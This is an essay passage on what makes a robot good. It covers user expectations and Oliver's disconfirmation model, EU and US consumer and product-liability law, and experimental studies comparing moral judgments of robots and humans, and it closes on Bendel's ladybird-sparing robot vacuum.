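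Kate Darling, who studies how people interact with robots, gives a more practical reply in an interview reposted by ISPR as *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*. She agrees that robots can't replace people, but thinks they are "better than nothing" as substitutes for therapy animals when real animals aren't possible and the aim is only to soothe someone. Sparrow could accept part of this. He allowed that a robot with soft fur and a warm body might relax people as a real animal does, and people can enjoy stroking a robot without believing that it loves them.

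Sparrow's argument is more persuasive about friendship than about comfort. If a woman in a nursing home strokes a robot dog because it calms her, it may be a good robot dog, and she needn't be mistaken about anything. If her family stop visiting because she has the dog for company, they are mistaken about what it can give her, even if she isn't. Sparrow accepted that his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality, and that there would then presumably be nothing wrong with loving it.

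## Is a good robot one that does what its users expect?

A robot pet can disappoint one owner and please another while behaving the same way. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of socially isolated college students who lived with a robot kitten, reports that some students had looked forward to something remarkably new and felt let down, while others had expected a familiar sort of gadget and were pleasantly surprised.

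Marketing researchers have a standard account of reactions like these. Richard Oliver, in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), proposed that a customer's satisfaction depends on what she expected and on "disconfirmation", how much better or worse than expected the product turned out to be. In the simplest version, disconfirmation is perceived performance minus expected performance. Suppose two people buy the same robot vacuum, it cleans equally well for both, and both rate its cleaning at 6 out of 10. The buyer who expected 8 is disappointed, because disconfirmation is 6 − 8 = −2, while the buyer who expected 4 is pleased, because it is 6 − 4 = +2.

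Oliver's model has two terms because expectations can also affect satisfaction directly. In a review called *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, Shukla, Mishra and Dwivedi (2023) explain that people may lean on what they expected when a complex technology is hard to judge. A simple way to write this is:

> satisfaction = b × expectation + c × (performance − expectation)

Here b is the direct effect of the expectation and c is the effect of disconfirmation. Rearranging gives c × performance + (b − c) × expectation, so lower expectations make owners happier only if c is larger than b. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the buyer who expected 8 scores 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and the one who expected 4 scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. If b and c are both 0.5, both buyers score 3. If b were larger than c, the buyer who expected more would be happier.

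Oliver found support for his model in a two-stage field study of people who had and hadn't had a flu vaccination. People can't easily judge how well a vaccine worked, because they don't notice the flu they didn't catch. Crumbs are easier to notice, so expectations might have a less direct effect on satisfaction with a vacuum cleaner, but the flu study can't show this.

A buyer may be pleased that a robot vacuum meets his expectations and still tell his friends that it is mediocre, so meeting a user's expectations does not guarantee that a robot works well.

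### Where people get their expectations

Most people have never used a social robot, a robot designed to talk and interact with people. The University of Skövde's *What do you expect from a social robot* describes how they draw their expectations from films and television series such as *Star Wars* and *Terminator*, in which robots think and feel as we do. Julia Rosén, a researcher at the university, calls the difference between what users expect and what robots can do the "expectation gap".

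In *Human Expectations of Social Robots* (2016), Minae Kwon, Malte Jung and Ross Knepper reported two studies with 674 participants in all. They found that a robot's appearance and behaviour both influenced what people thought it could do. A few human abilities, such as speaking and taking turns, could be enough to make people overestimate its other abilities. Kwon and her colleagues concluded that adding social skills to a robot could make it harder to work with.

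People make this mistake because human abilities come together. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* (Malle, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking on a toy. We would never think to check this with a human tutor. The paper also mentions a robot that asks "How are you?" but can't answer the same question. Language models have made the second example look dated, but a robot that chats easily may tempt people even more to assume that it has a person's other abilities.

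People may also hold robots to a higher standard because they see them as more than tools. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025), an interview study on customer service in Dubai, explains high expectations this way. An ordinary robot vacuum gives its owner fewer social cues than a social robot does, but if it had a friendly voice, she might start to assume it could tell a sock from a piece of fluff.

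Malle and his colleagues doubt that telling people the truth is a very effective remedy. People don't read manuals, and even someone who has read one may find it hard to resist the impression that eyes, speech and self-propelled movement create. In one study they cite, children who had been shown that a robot was only a mechanism still treated it as socially as other children did. Malle and his colleagues would prefer designers to avoid misleading cues. They borrow the idea of "honest design" from the German designer Dieter Rams, who thought that a product shouldn't look more powerful or valuable than it is.

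An introduction may still help if it comes before the robot has made its own impression. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) reports advice from communities that support children with language disorders and families forced to migrate. Participants wanted children to get to know the robot before any serious questions began. A short video could prepare them, or an adult could introduce the robot, then hand over to it. This advice comes from experience, and it would take a trial to find out how much difference the video makes.

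### Measuring the gap

To find out whether a robot met someone's expectations, researchers have to ask about those expectations before the person meets it. *The Social Robot Expectation Gap Evaluation Framework* (Rosén, Lindblom and Billing, 2022) proposes collecting data on users' feelings, on how they think about the robot, and on behaviour and performance, then comparing the different kinds of data. The comparison is useful because a person may say out of politeness that the interaction went well, even if they kept moving away from the robot.

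*Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) reports a small before-and-after comparison. Disabled students answered five questions about a robot that might help them with studying, advocacy and finding services, then met one and answered again. After the meeting, they rated such a robot as less useful to them (p = .034) and felt more apprehensive about it (p = .012). Their answers to the other three questions, including whether the robot was a good idea at all, didn't change significantly.

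The results fit the idea of an expectation gap, but they are fragile. Asking five questions gives five chances to find a difference by luck. A common and rather strict correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of questions, which gives .01, and neither result would pass. A drop in the ratings also doesn't show that the students had expected too much of robots in general, because they may just have met a disappointing robot.

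A larger experiment seems at first to show that expectations hardly matter. In *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, Horstmann and Krämer (2020) had 162 people, nearly all students, interact with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant first read a text presenting Nao as either a future assistant or a future competitor for human jobs. Nao then tried to guess which of 32 celebrities and fictional characters the participant had in mind, and the two took turns asking each other personal questions. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from the next room. For half the participants it conversed quite naturally, while for the rest it made grammatical mistakes, misheard answers and at times understood only "yes" and "no".

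Nao's skill had the strongest effect. Participants who met the clumsy version thought it less sociable and less competent, and they liked the interaction less. Those who had read about a competitor also thought Nao less sociable.

Horstmann and Krämer concluded that behaviour is more decisive than expectations. But the expectation they varied was about the robot's future role. Everyone in both groups had read that Nao's interaction skills were very advanced. The clumsy Nao was therefore both a poor robot and a disappointment to the people who met it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. To test Oliver's sum, someone would have to promise half the participants a skilled robot and half a clumsy one, then give half of each group the other kind.

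### Likeable mistakes and misplaced trust

Another experiment with Nao seems to show the opposite. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had 45 people answer a robot's questions and build things from Lego with it. The robot worked flawlessly for some of them and made mistakes with others, including technical failures and breaches of social norms. People liked the faulty robot significantly better, but they didn't rate it as significantly more or less intelligent or humanlike.

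Mirnig and her colleagues compared this to the "pratfall effect", a finding from social psychology that a competent person can become more likeable after a blunder. The effect may also explain why Horstmann and Krämer's participants reacted so differently. A few mistakes in a conversation that otherwise works can be charming, but a robot that keeps mishearing is tiring. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and questionnaires. Whatever the explanation, an owner may be fond of a robot vacuum that regularly gets tangled in the curtains and still advise others to buy a different model.

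People can also keep high expectations of a robot after seeing evidence that should have lowered them. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room on the way. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed to an exit the participants hadn't used before. All 26 followed its directions, including those who had just seen it get lost. In a small follow-up study, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

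Following a robot doesn't prove that a person trusts it. Volunteers in a university building may assume that nobody will let them get hurt, whatever the robot does. But the results suggest that people don't simply update their expectations to match what a robot has just done. The label and the apparent emergency seem to have influenced the volunteers more than the wrong turn did. Users' confidence in a robot is therefore weak evidence that the robot is good, and that confidence may make a bad robot more dangerous.

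### Improving a robot by lowering hopes

Subtracting expectations from performance creates a further problem. A maker who wants to turn −2 into +2 can build a vacuum that cleans better or, more cheaply, persuade buyers to expect 4 instead of 8. If a good robot were just one that met its users' expectations, a label on the box that lowered those expectations would make the robot better without changing how well it cleans.

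Shukla and colleagues give the example of early versions of Windows, which many people found useful despite problems with performance and stability, because they had no settled idea of how stable a computer should be.

Companies can also deliberately reduce customers' disappointment. Mikolon, Quaiser and Wieseke, in *Don't try harder*, studied 1,254 airline customers and tested "customer inoculation", which prepares people for a service failure before it happens. It softened the drop in satisfaction when something went wrong, without making customers less satisfied when nothing did. This may be kind to passengers, but it doesn't improve the service they receive.

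Lowering buyers' expectations helps a robot's maker only up to a point. If a buyer expects a vacuum to score 2 out of 10 and it does, performance minus expectation is zero, but her floor is still filthy. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a guide for researchers, acknowledges that confirming someone's low expectations is unlikely to satisfy her. She may be less upset than someone who had hoped for better, as one theory of emotion described in Shepperd and McNulty's *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes* (2002) predicts, but that doesn't mean she is satisfied. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) similarly says that a good conversation with a robot requires the user's expectations to match the robot's abilities, but that the interaction may still be poor if the robot can do very little.

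Some researchers have replaced expectations with other standards, such as what customers want or what would be ideal. If the buyer who expected 2 had wanted 9, a robot that delivers 2 is seven points short, and the warning on the box doesn't change that. But wants are no more reliable a standard than expectations. Someone may want a vacuum that is silent, climbs stairs and never needs emptying, but failing to do all of this doesn't make a vacuum bad.

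### Predicting and demanding

A more promising reply is that only some expectations count. "I expect it to clean the kitchen" can be a prediction or a demand. A person can predict that the robot will clean the kitchen without having any right to complain if it doesn't, but someone who demands it thinks she has that right.

In a chapter of Loh and Loh's *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), the philosophers Jacqueline Bellon and Tom Poljanšek apply to machines the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between "cognitive" and "normative" expectations. The two differ in how a person reacts to disappointment. If a stone is heavier than it looked, we revise our cognitive, or predictive, expectation and lift more carefully next time. When a normative expectation is disappointed, we keep it and conclude that something or someone is at fault.

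A user can predict what a robot will do and also have a view about what it ought to do. After a month with a bad robot vacuum, its owner predicts that it will miss the crumbs under the table, so she sweeps there first, but she still thinks it ought to pick them up. This partly answers the problem of lowered hopes, because a discouraging notice on the box may change what she predicts without changing what she can rightly demand.

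When is she justified in demanding it? Bellon and Poljanšek suggest two conditions. It must be the function or task of the thing to behave as she demands, or at least something it ought to do, and there must be somebody who can answer for it if it doesn't. A stick that a hiker picks up in the woods fails the second condition, so when it snaps he can be annoyed, but he can't claim that anyone owed him a better stick. A robot vacuum meets both. Its makers designed it to clean floors and a shop sold it for that purpose, so the owner's demand is really addressed to people, such as the manufacturer, the programmers or whoever installed it. (This doesn't stop anyone from shouting at the machine. The ancient Stoic Chrysippus had already noticed people biting their keys when a door wouldn't open.)

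However, this reply makes the owner's expectation largely redundant. If she is entitled to a clean floor because that is what vacuum cleaners are for, the standard comes from the machine's function, and "it did what I was entitled to expect" is a roundabout way of saying that it is a good vacuum cleaner. At worst the account is circular, since we would be calling the machine good because it does what people may expect of a good machine.

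User expectations are not an entirely redundant standard, because some of them rest on promises. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a robot vacuum as quiet enough to run beside a sleeping baby, but it is as loud as its rivals. It may clean as well as they do, but its owner, unlike theirs, was entitled to a quieter machine and didn't get one. The same applies to anything the seller agreed to when she described her home to him.

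A maker can also lower buyers' expectations by promising less. If a vacuum is labelled "for hard floors only", buyers can't demand clean carpets. This seems fair because, although the label doesn't make the vacuum any better at cleaning, it tells people with carpets to buy something else. It would be much less fair if the manufacturer labelled the vacuum "may catch fire" and then claimed that nobody could complain about a fire. Buyers must keep some entitlements regardless of what the label says.

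### What a buyer can demand in law

European sales law distinguishes what a buyer privately hopes for from what she can reasonably demand. EU Directive 2019/771, which member states have had to apply since January 2022, covers goods that consumers buy from businesses. These must match the contract, including any special purpose that the buyer told the seller about and the seller accepted. They must also be fit for the normal uses of such goods, and have the qualities that are normal for their type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. Advertising affects what a consumer may reasonably expect, so a manufacturer can raise the standard for its own product.

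If comparable models also clean at about 6 out of 10, the buyer who had hoped the vacuum would manage 8 has no claim against the seller. If the advertisements promised 8, she probably does have one, unless the seller can show, for instance, that the advertisements had been corrected before she bought it. If she had told the seller about her two long-haired dogs and he had accepted that the vacuum had to pick up their hair, she could insist on that even though most buyers couldn't. Test standards for cleaning performance could help a court decide what is normal.

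The buyer who expected only 4 is delighted with his vacuum, but if comparable vacuums clean at 8, it may well not conform to the contract. He would then have a legal right to a repair or replacement, though he may never think to use it.

A seller can lower the standard only if he tells the buyer specifically that a particular characteristic falls short and she accepts this expressly and separately when she buys. A shop could sell a display model with a worn battery this way. Printing "Don't expect much" on the box wouldn't be enough, because it identifies no particular shortcoming and nobody has separately agreed to it.

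The standard also applies after the sale. Buyers of goods with digital elements are entitled to the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the goods in conformity for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. A robot vacuum whose app stops working after a few months could fall short even if its motor still works.

A whole industry could still lower consumers' expectations. If every manufacturer fitted a weaker motor, weak motors would in time become normal for goods of that type. The requirement that goods have the quality consumers may reasonably expect gives little protection against this, since what it is reasonable to expect of a vacuum depends a good deal on what other vacuums do.

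### What people can demand about safety

Under EU Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. According to the preamble, courts should consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular person is. An owner's nervousness or recklessness therefore doesn't affect whether her robot vacuum is defective. The directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under a 1985 directive, which has a similar test.

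Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. That ability could matter if a vacuum learned a new route and began to push a portable heater towards the curtains. A vacuum that only leaves crumbs behind isn't defective in this sense, because the test concerns safety, not fitness for use. The preamble also rules out relying on a warning label, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

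American courts have used two tests for dangerous designs, and the law varies from state to state. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, set out the consumer-expectations test in 1965 in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under this test, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer, with the knowledge common in her community, would expect. In its *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, the Institute favoured a risk-utility test for designs. Under this test, a court considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

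A robot vacuum might have an exposed brush that can catch a toddler's fingers. Because the danger is obvious, the vacuum may be no more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would think, and the manufacturer could win under the first test. Under the second, the cost of a guard matters. If the manufacturer sells 100,000 machines, adding a $2 guard to each would cost $200,000. If the guards would prevent 25 injuries with an average cost of $10,000, they would save $250,000, and leaving them out looks unreasonable. Real cases rarely have such clear figures, and a court would also consider whether the guard made the vacuum worse at cleaning.

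The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If every battery of the best available type had a tiny chance of exploding, and nobody could make a safer one at an affordable price, a vacuum cleaner that used one might fail the consumer-expectations test, because ordinary consumers don't expect vacuum cleaners to explode. The design could still pass the risk-utility test, because there would be no reasonable alternative.

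California allows injured people to use either test, following *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), its supreme court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The test is therefore hard to apply to new kinds of household robot. People know roughly how safe a toaster should be, but if most of what they know about humanoid robots comes from films, their expectations aren't a very good guide to what a manufacturer owes them. A robot vacuum probably falls in between, since many people have now lived with one.

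### People who never bought the robot

The expectations discussed so far have mostly been the buyer's, but robots also affect other people. A guest can trip over a robot vacuum, and the family downstairs can hear it bumping into furniture at night. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 publications on robots in healthcare, education and private homes. Its list of concerns includes the invasion of bystanders' privacy, which it treats as a problem of consent. Visitors to a home where the vacuum has a camera haven't agreed to be filmed, though the owner may have when she set up the app.

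Sales law is little help to the visitor, because he has no contract with the shop. Product liability law helps him more. Under the new EU directive, anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation, whether or not he bought it. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court went further and suggested that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers. A buyer can inspect a product and choose a manufacturer with a good reputation, but a bystander usually can't do either.

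Oliver's sum is hard to work out for a visitor who doesn't know that the vacuum exists, because the visitor made no prediction to subtract. Once he finds out, he can still object that it shouldn't have filmed him in the hall. A normative expectation can therefore be a claim that a person has without ever having thought about it.

This means that whose expectations count depends on what the vacuum is doing. The owner can mostly decide when it runs and which rooms it cleans first, but she can't decide alone whether it may trip people up or film them, even if she is satisfied with the machine. The owner who hoped that his vacuum would run at the neighbour's cat was not entitled to expect it to. Once the claims of everyone a robot affects count, though, saying that it did what people were entitled to expect comes close to saying that it did the right thing.

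## Do people hold robots and humans to the same standard of goodness?

A robot vacuum that runs over a cat's tail does about as much harm as a guest who steps on it. To test whether people judge robots and humans alike, psychologists can show some volunteers a robot and others a human who behaves the same way.

In 2021, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published one of the closest comparisons of how people judge robots and humans. She distinguished two ways a robot can go wrong. In a functional deviation, it makes an error or does something that doesn't suit the situation, such as forgetting what someone told it or suddenly showing emotion when its job is purely practical. A functional deviation isn't always a malfunction, since a robot that shows emotion at the wrong moment may be working as its designers intended. In a moral deviation, the robot breaks a principle of right conduct,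 for instance by harming someone. Banks added that people may call a robot bad simply because it falls short of what they expected, which is another example of the expectation gap. Her experiments dealt with moral deviations.

### Two agents called Ray

Banks's robot was a Robothespian, a human-sized android with a woman's face and voice. The human was a young woman who answered at about the robot's pace and in a similar tone. Both were called Ray.

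A narrator put seven dilemmas to Ray. Six came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty, and the seventh concerned a non-moral norm. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (Banks and Koban, 2021) describes a similar set, in which the non-moral norm was politeness and the fairness dilemma gave Ray a chance to cheat on an exam for a job. Each volunteer saw Ray either uphold the principle every time or break it every time. Volunteers rated each answer on a seven-point scale from bad to good, and rated how responsible Ray was for it.

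In the first study, 402 Americans watched videos online. They rated upholding a principle as better than breaking it in all seven dilemmas, and it made hardly any difference whether Ray was a robot or a woman. The dilemmas about care and liberty produced small exceptions, which Banks considered negligible.

A study of this size can miss a modest difference. About 200 people saw each Ray, and Banks used a strict threshold for significance because she was running several tests. A simple comparison would then have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), and would often miss a smaller one.

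For the second study, 92 people from a city in the south-western United States met Ray in a laboratory. They sat about eight feet away and read the dilemmas aloud, while a hidden operator controlled the robot. The results were mostly the same, with two exceptions. Upholding and breaking loyalty got similar ratings, perhaps because nearly half the volunteers took that dilemma to be about some other principle. The other exception was fairness, where the average ratings depended on which Ray people had met:

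| Ray's answer | Robot | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld fairness | 6.33 | 4.94 |
| Broke fairness | 2.14 | 4.38 |

Volunteers seem to have given the robot more credit than the woman for being fair and to have judged it more harshly for being unfair. But the woman's two averages are strangely close, only about half a point apart, when few people think that cheating is almost as good as honesty. She met 34 people, so each average comes from about 17 ratings. The standard deviations were 2.3 and 2.7, close to the maximum of about 3 that would result if half the volunteers chose 1 and half chose 7. With so few ratings and so much disagreement, the true gap for the woman could be more than two points, or there could be none.

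Banks also couldn't assign people to the two Rays at random. The robot was too big to take apart and move between sessions, so the earlier volunteers met the robot and the later ones met the woman. Any difference between early and late volunteers could look like a difference between robots and humans. Banks also suggests that worries about machines replacing workers may have affected the ratings, because the script touched on keeping a job. For example, someone might resent a robot for cheating its way into a job even if they would forgive a woman for doing so.

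In both studies, Ray followed a script and only said what she would do, and each volunteer met a Ray who was either consistently good or consistently bad. People may react differently to a robot that they catch cheating, or to one that is honest one day and cheats the next.

### Good without credit

After rating the answers, Banks's volunteers also judged Ray's mind, her capacity for morality and how far they trusted her. Bad conduct generally went with lower trust for both the robot and the woman. In the laboratory, however, people seemed to think less of the woman when they judged that she had behaved badly and was responsible for it, but less of the robot for bad conduct whether or not they held it responsible. The robot also tended to get higher ratings for trust and moral capacity when people thought it had behaved well but bore little responsibility. Banks concluded that robots have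 a greater burden to behave well, because they "may only be good without credit".

It is plausible that people can judge a robot's conduct and predict what it will do without holding it responsible. An owner whose robot vacuum has run over the cat's tail will probably shut the vacuum out of the room next time without thinking it guilty.

The statistics behind the contrast are weak, though. Banks used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of ratings that best match each other. One set had 14 ratings of conduct and responsibility, and the other had six judgments of Ray. With 20 measures and only 34 people, this method can produce an almost perfect match by chance. The two sets shared 99.9% of their variance for the woman in the laboratory, compared with 89.3% for the woman online, where the sample was much larger. In the online study, responsibility for moral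 conduct had little to do with how people judged either Ray. The finding that robots are seen as good without getting credit for it therefore depends mainly on the smaller study.

### A runaway train

Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people judge robots and humans differently. Their two online experiments, with 316 people in all, used a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway train by diverting it towards one other person. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one for the many, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't. They blamed humans more for making the sacrifice. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports more evidence of this asymmetry from three further studies.

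Only part of the original result has held up well. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the first of the 2015 experiments. In that sample, 73.5% thought it permissible for a robot to divert the train and 65.4% for a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports that later American replications found no difference in what people thought robots and humans should do. Across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, people blamed robots and humans about equally for making the sacrifice, but blamed robots more for letting the larger group die.

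Komatsu and colleagues then compared Japan with the United States. In the larger of their two experiments, the train was about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot could stop it by opening a chute, but another miner would fall through and die. In the analysis, 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans rated blame on a sliding scale from none to the most possible. On average, they blamed the robot more than the repairman for leaving the four miners to die (23.7 versus 14.3), but blamed the two almost equally for opening the chute (42.4 versus 41.2).

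The difference for letting the miners die is a Cohen's *d* of 0.36, meaning that the two averages are 0.36 standard deviations apart. It was 0.42 among the Japanese and 0.24 among the Americans, and the American figure wasn't statistically significant on its own. The two countries differed more over what was permissible. Among the Japanese participants, 50.6% would let the robot open the chute, but only 39.7% would let the repairman. The Americans made almost no distinction, at 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the repairman.

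Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people blame a robot more than a man for doing nothing because they can sympathise with the man. On this account, people can easily imagine why he might be unable to bring himself to kill someone, but find it harder to imagine why a robot would hesitate. If so, people may hold the two to the same standard but accept more excuses from the human.

These results conflict with Banks's less than they first appear to. Her volunteers judged conduct such as cheating, which is hard to justify, so they had fewer excuses to imagine. The difference in blame is also about the size of the smallest effect her online study could reliably detect. The robots may have looked different, too. Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors found that people who read about the robot and the train tended to picture a mechanical-looking robot. According to *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions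 of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), that work found that only mechanical-looking robots got more blame for inaction than for action. People judged humanoid robots more as they judged humans, and Ray had a face and a voice.

The blame studies also leave out many people who don't think a robot can deserve blame. Researchers ask participants to explain their answers, and exclude those who write, for example, that a robot has no moral compass or only follows its programmers. In three earlier American studies, this removed about 32% of those who had read about a robot. In the first experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, it removed 16% of the Japanese participants who had read about one. Starr and colleagues excluded 38.9%. So the finding that people blame robots more applies only to people who are willing to blame a robot at all.

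### Who is allowed to decide?

People are much less willing to let machines make moral decisions than these modest differences in blame might suggest. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians. In most of them, participants were asked whether it was appropriate for a machine or a human to make a decision, whether that machine or human should be the one to make it, and whether this should be forbidden. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

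| Decision | Machine | Human | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

The surgery cases show that this wasn't only a fear of bad results. A child has a damaged spine, and an operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him. His parents can't be reached. In one version, a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and in the other, a doctor does. Even when the child recovered fully, participants thought it less permissible for HealthComp to decide than for the doctor. Bigman and Gray got a similar result with a missile strike, whether it killed a terrorist or four children on their way to school.

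They also looked for ways to make people less averse to a machine deciding. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. Giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions didn't make a significant difference. A better record helped if people could compare it with Dr Jones's. Only 7% of participants chose HealthComp when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did when its rate was 95% and his was still 75%.

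When separate groups rated only HealthComp or only Dr Jones, the success rate made no significant difference, and HealthComp averaged 2.49 against 2.94 for the doctor. The article reports an effect size of 0.34 for the gap between them (partial eta squared, the share of variation this factor explains after setting aside what other factors explain), but the value calculated from its test statistic is about 0.03. That is a small effect, and the weakest of the comparisons between HealthComp and Dr Jones.

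In these studies, Bigman and Gray asked who may decide, and they acknowledge that they didn't study blame. Banks asked mainly about the goodness of the act, while Malle and his colleagues asked about blame and what the agent was permitted to do. Jason's mother, for example, could think that operating was the right decision, that nobody deserves blame, and that the hospital should never have let a computer decide. She might say much the same about a medical student who operated without permission and saved him.

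A robot could therefore do as well as a human on the first measure and much worse on the third without people's judgments being inconsistent. Bigman and Gray also didn't test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions. People might be just as reluctant to let a computer make other personal decisions, such as choosing their children's names.

### Mind, morality and trust

Bigman and Gray's explanation is partly that machines seem to lack a full mind. Their participants rated machines lower than humans on thinking and planning, and much lower on feeling. These ratings statistically accounted for some of the difference in permissibility, and for most of it in several studies. But someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding on surgery may rate its mind lower for that reason, and the analysis can't rule this out.

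People may also judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness in a single quick impression. Banks tested this idea on people meeting a robot for the first time in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024; HRI stands for human-robot interaction). In the first of three studies, 422 people read a claim about a robot, such as that it had no authentic intelligence, and then watched a video of it introducing itself. They rated whether it had a mind, was capable of morality, could feel pain and was trustworthy. All four ratings tended to rise and fall together, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A negative claim about any one quality tended to lower the ratings overall.

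In the second study, 400 people watched either the robot or a woman. The ratings correlated slightly more strongly for the woman, though Banks had expected the opposite. In the third, 42 students met one or the other in person, and none of the four ratings of the robot correlated significantly.

That last result may only reflect the small number of students. If half of them met the robot, a correlation would have to be above about 0.43 to be significant, and some of the correlations in the first online study were well below that. But the students' ratings of the robot were also less consistent overall than the online ratings, so there may have been a real change. Several students found the robot unsettling because its air-powered "muscles" hissed and its eyes darted about or stared. The students may have paid closer attention to the robot in front of them and relied less on a general impression.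 They were also mostly studying information science, and probably knew more about machines than the online volunteers did.

The distinction between functional and moral goodness also applies to trust. People can consider a robot a capable adviser but a less ethical one than a human who gives the same advice. Starr and colleagues had people read about a repairman who asks a human or robot assistant whether to divert a runaway train. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants gave the human 4.55 for moral trust, which covers being ethical and sincere, and the robot 3.66. Trust in the assistants' reliability and capability showed no overall difference, but when the advice was to save the larger group, the robot scored higher, at 5.15 to the human's 4.66.

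### What ratings can show about a word

People who took the robot Ray for a mere machine still called some of its answers very good and others very bad. These ratings are some evidence that people don't reserve "good" and "bad" for the acts of responsible agents. If they did, these people should have found the question odd and perhaps chosen the middle of the scale.

The scale gave them no way to reject the question, but the reasons people wrote in the first experiment by Komatsu and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the Japanese participants explained what it was permissible for a robot to do, 7% objected that a robot wasn't a proper target of moral judgment, compared with 15% when they explained how much blame it deserved. Many people therefore seem to think that what a robot does can be right or wrong, even if the robot can't deserve blame. This supports distinguishing goodness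 of conduct from goodness of character, at least as a description of how people talk.

But equal ratings don't prove that people applied the same standard. Each of Banks's volunteers met only one Ray, so a 6 may have meant "good, for a robot" when given to the robot and "good, for a person" when given to the woman. Direct comparison can matter a lot. In the two versions of the test of HealthComp's record, people were impressed by its better success rate only when they could compare it directly with the doctor's. A study that asked the same people to rate both Rays side by side would be more informative, though some of them might then give equal ratings just to seem fair.

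A scale from bad to good also leaves out the noun that gives "good" its meaning. One volunteer may rate a robot's cheating as 2 because cheating is wrong, which is a moral deviation. Another may give the same rating because they think a machine that cheats must be faulty, which is a functional deviation. Asking volunteers how to correct the problem might distinguish these judgments, since the second volunteer would presumably suggest a repair.

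Differences between countries raise a similar problem. The Japanese participants were more willing to let a robot open the chute than to let a man do it, but the Americans weren't. The same percentages could arise because "permissible" and its Japanese translation differ slightly in meaning, or because the two groups understand the word alike but disagree about robots, as Hare's missionary and cannibals disagree about who is good.

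A survey also cannot establish that people are right. For centuries many people called whales fish, and a careful poll would have recorded this accurately even though whales are mammals. If nine in ten people said that a robot was good in the way a kind neighbour is, that would be a striking fact about those people, but someone who doubted that the robot had ever acted out of kindness would still want to know what went on inside it.

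## What happens when the senses of "good" conflict?

An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up spiders and beetles along with the crumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes one that would spare ladybirds. Bendel had published a design study in 2014, and in January 2017 he advertised a project for students to build a prototype.

The robot would use several methods to recognise a ladybird. Colour sensors would detect something red or yellowish, pattern recognition would measure the spots and the distances between them, and image recognition would identify the whole animal. Bendel wanted to combine these methods because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

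A decision tree, a branching series of questions, determines what the robot does next. The questions include whether something is in its path and, if so, whether it is an animal and how big it is. A ladybird, unlike a cat, is small enough for the robot to suck up, so the robot stops and can alert the owner, who may carry the insect outside. Bendel annotated the branches with moral, economic and safety reasons. These notes are meant to help programmers justify their choices. The robot wouldn't reason from them, so it would probably be what Moor called an implicit ethical agent.

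Stopping can make the robot clean worse. If it meets a ladybird ten minutes into a forty-minute run while its owner is at work, three-quarters of the floor will still be dirty when she gets home. She can truthfully say that it cleaned badly today and, if it's right to spare a harmless insect, that it did the right thing. Whether it is a worse cleaner in general depends on how often this happens. One ladybird a year hardly matters, but a house where ladybirds spend the winter might never get a full clean.

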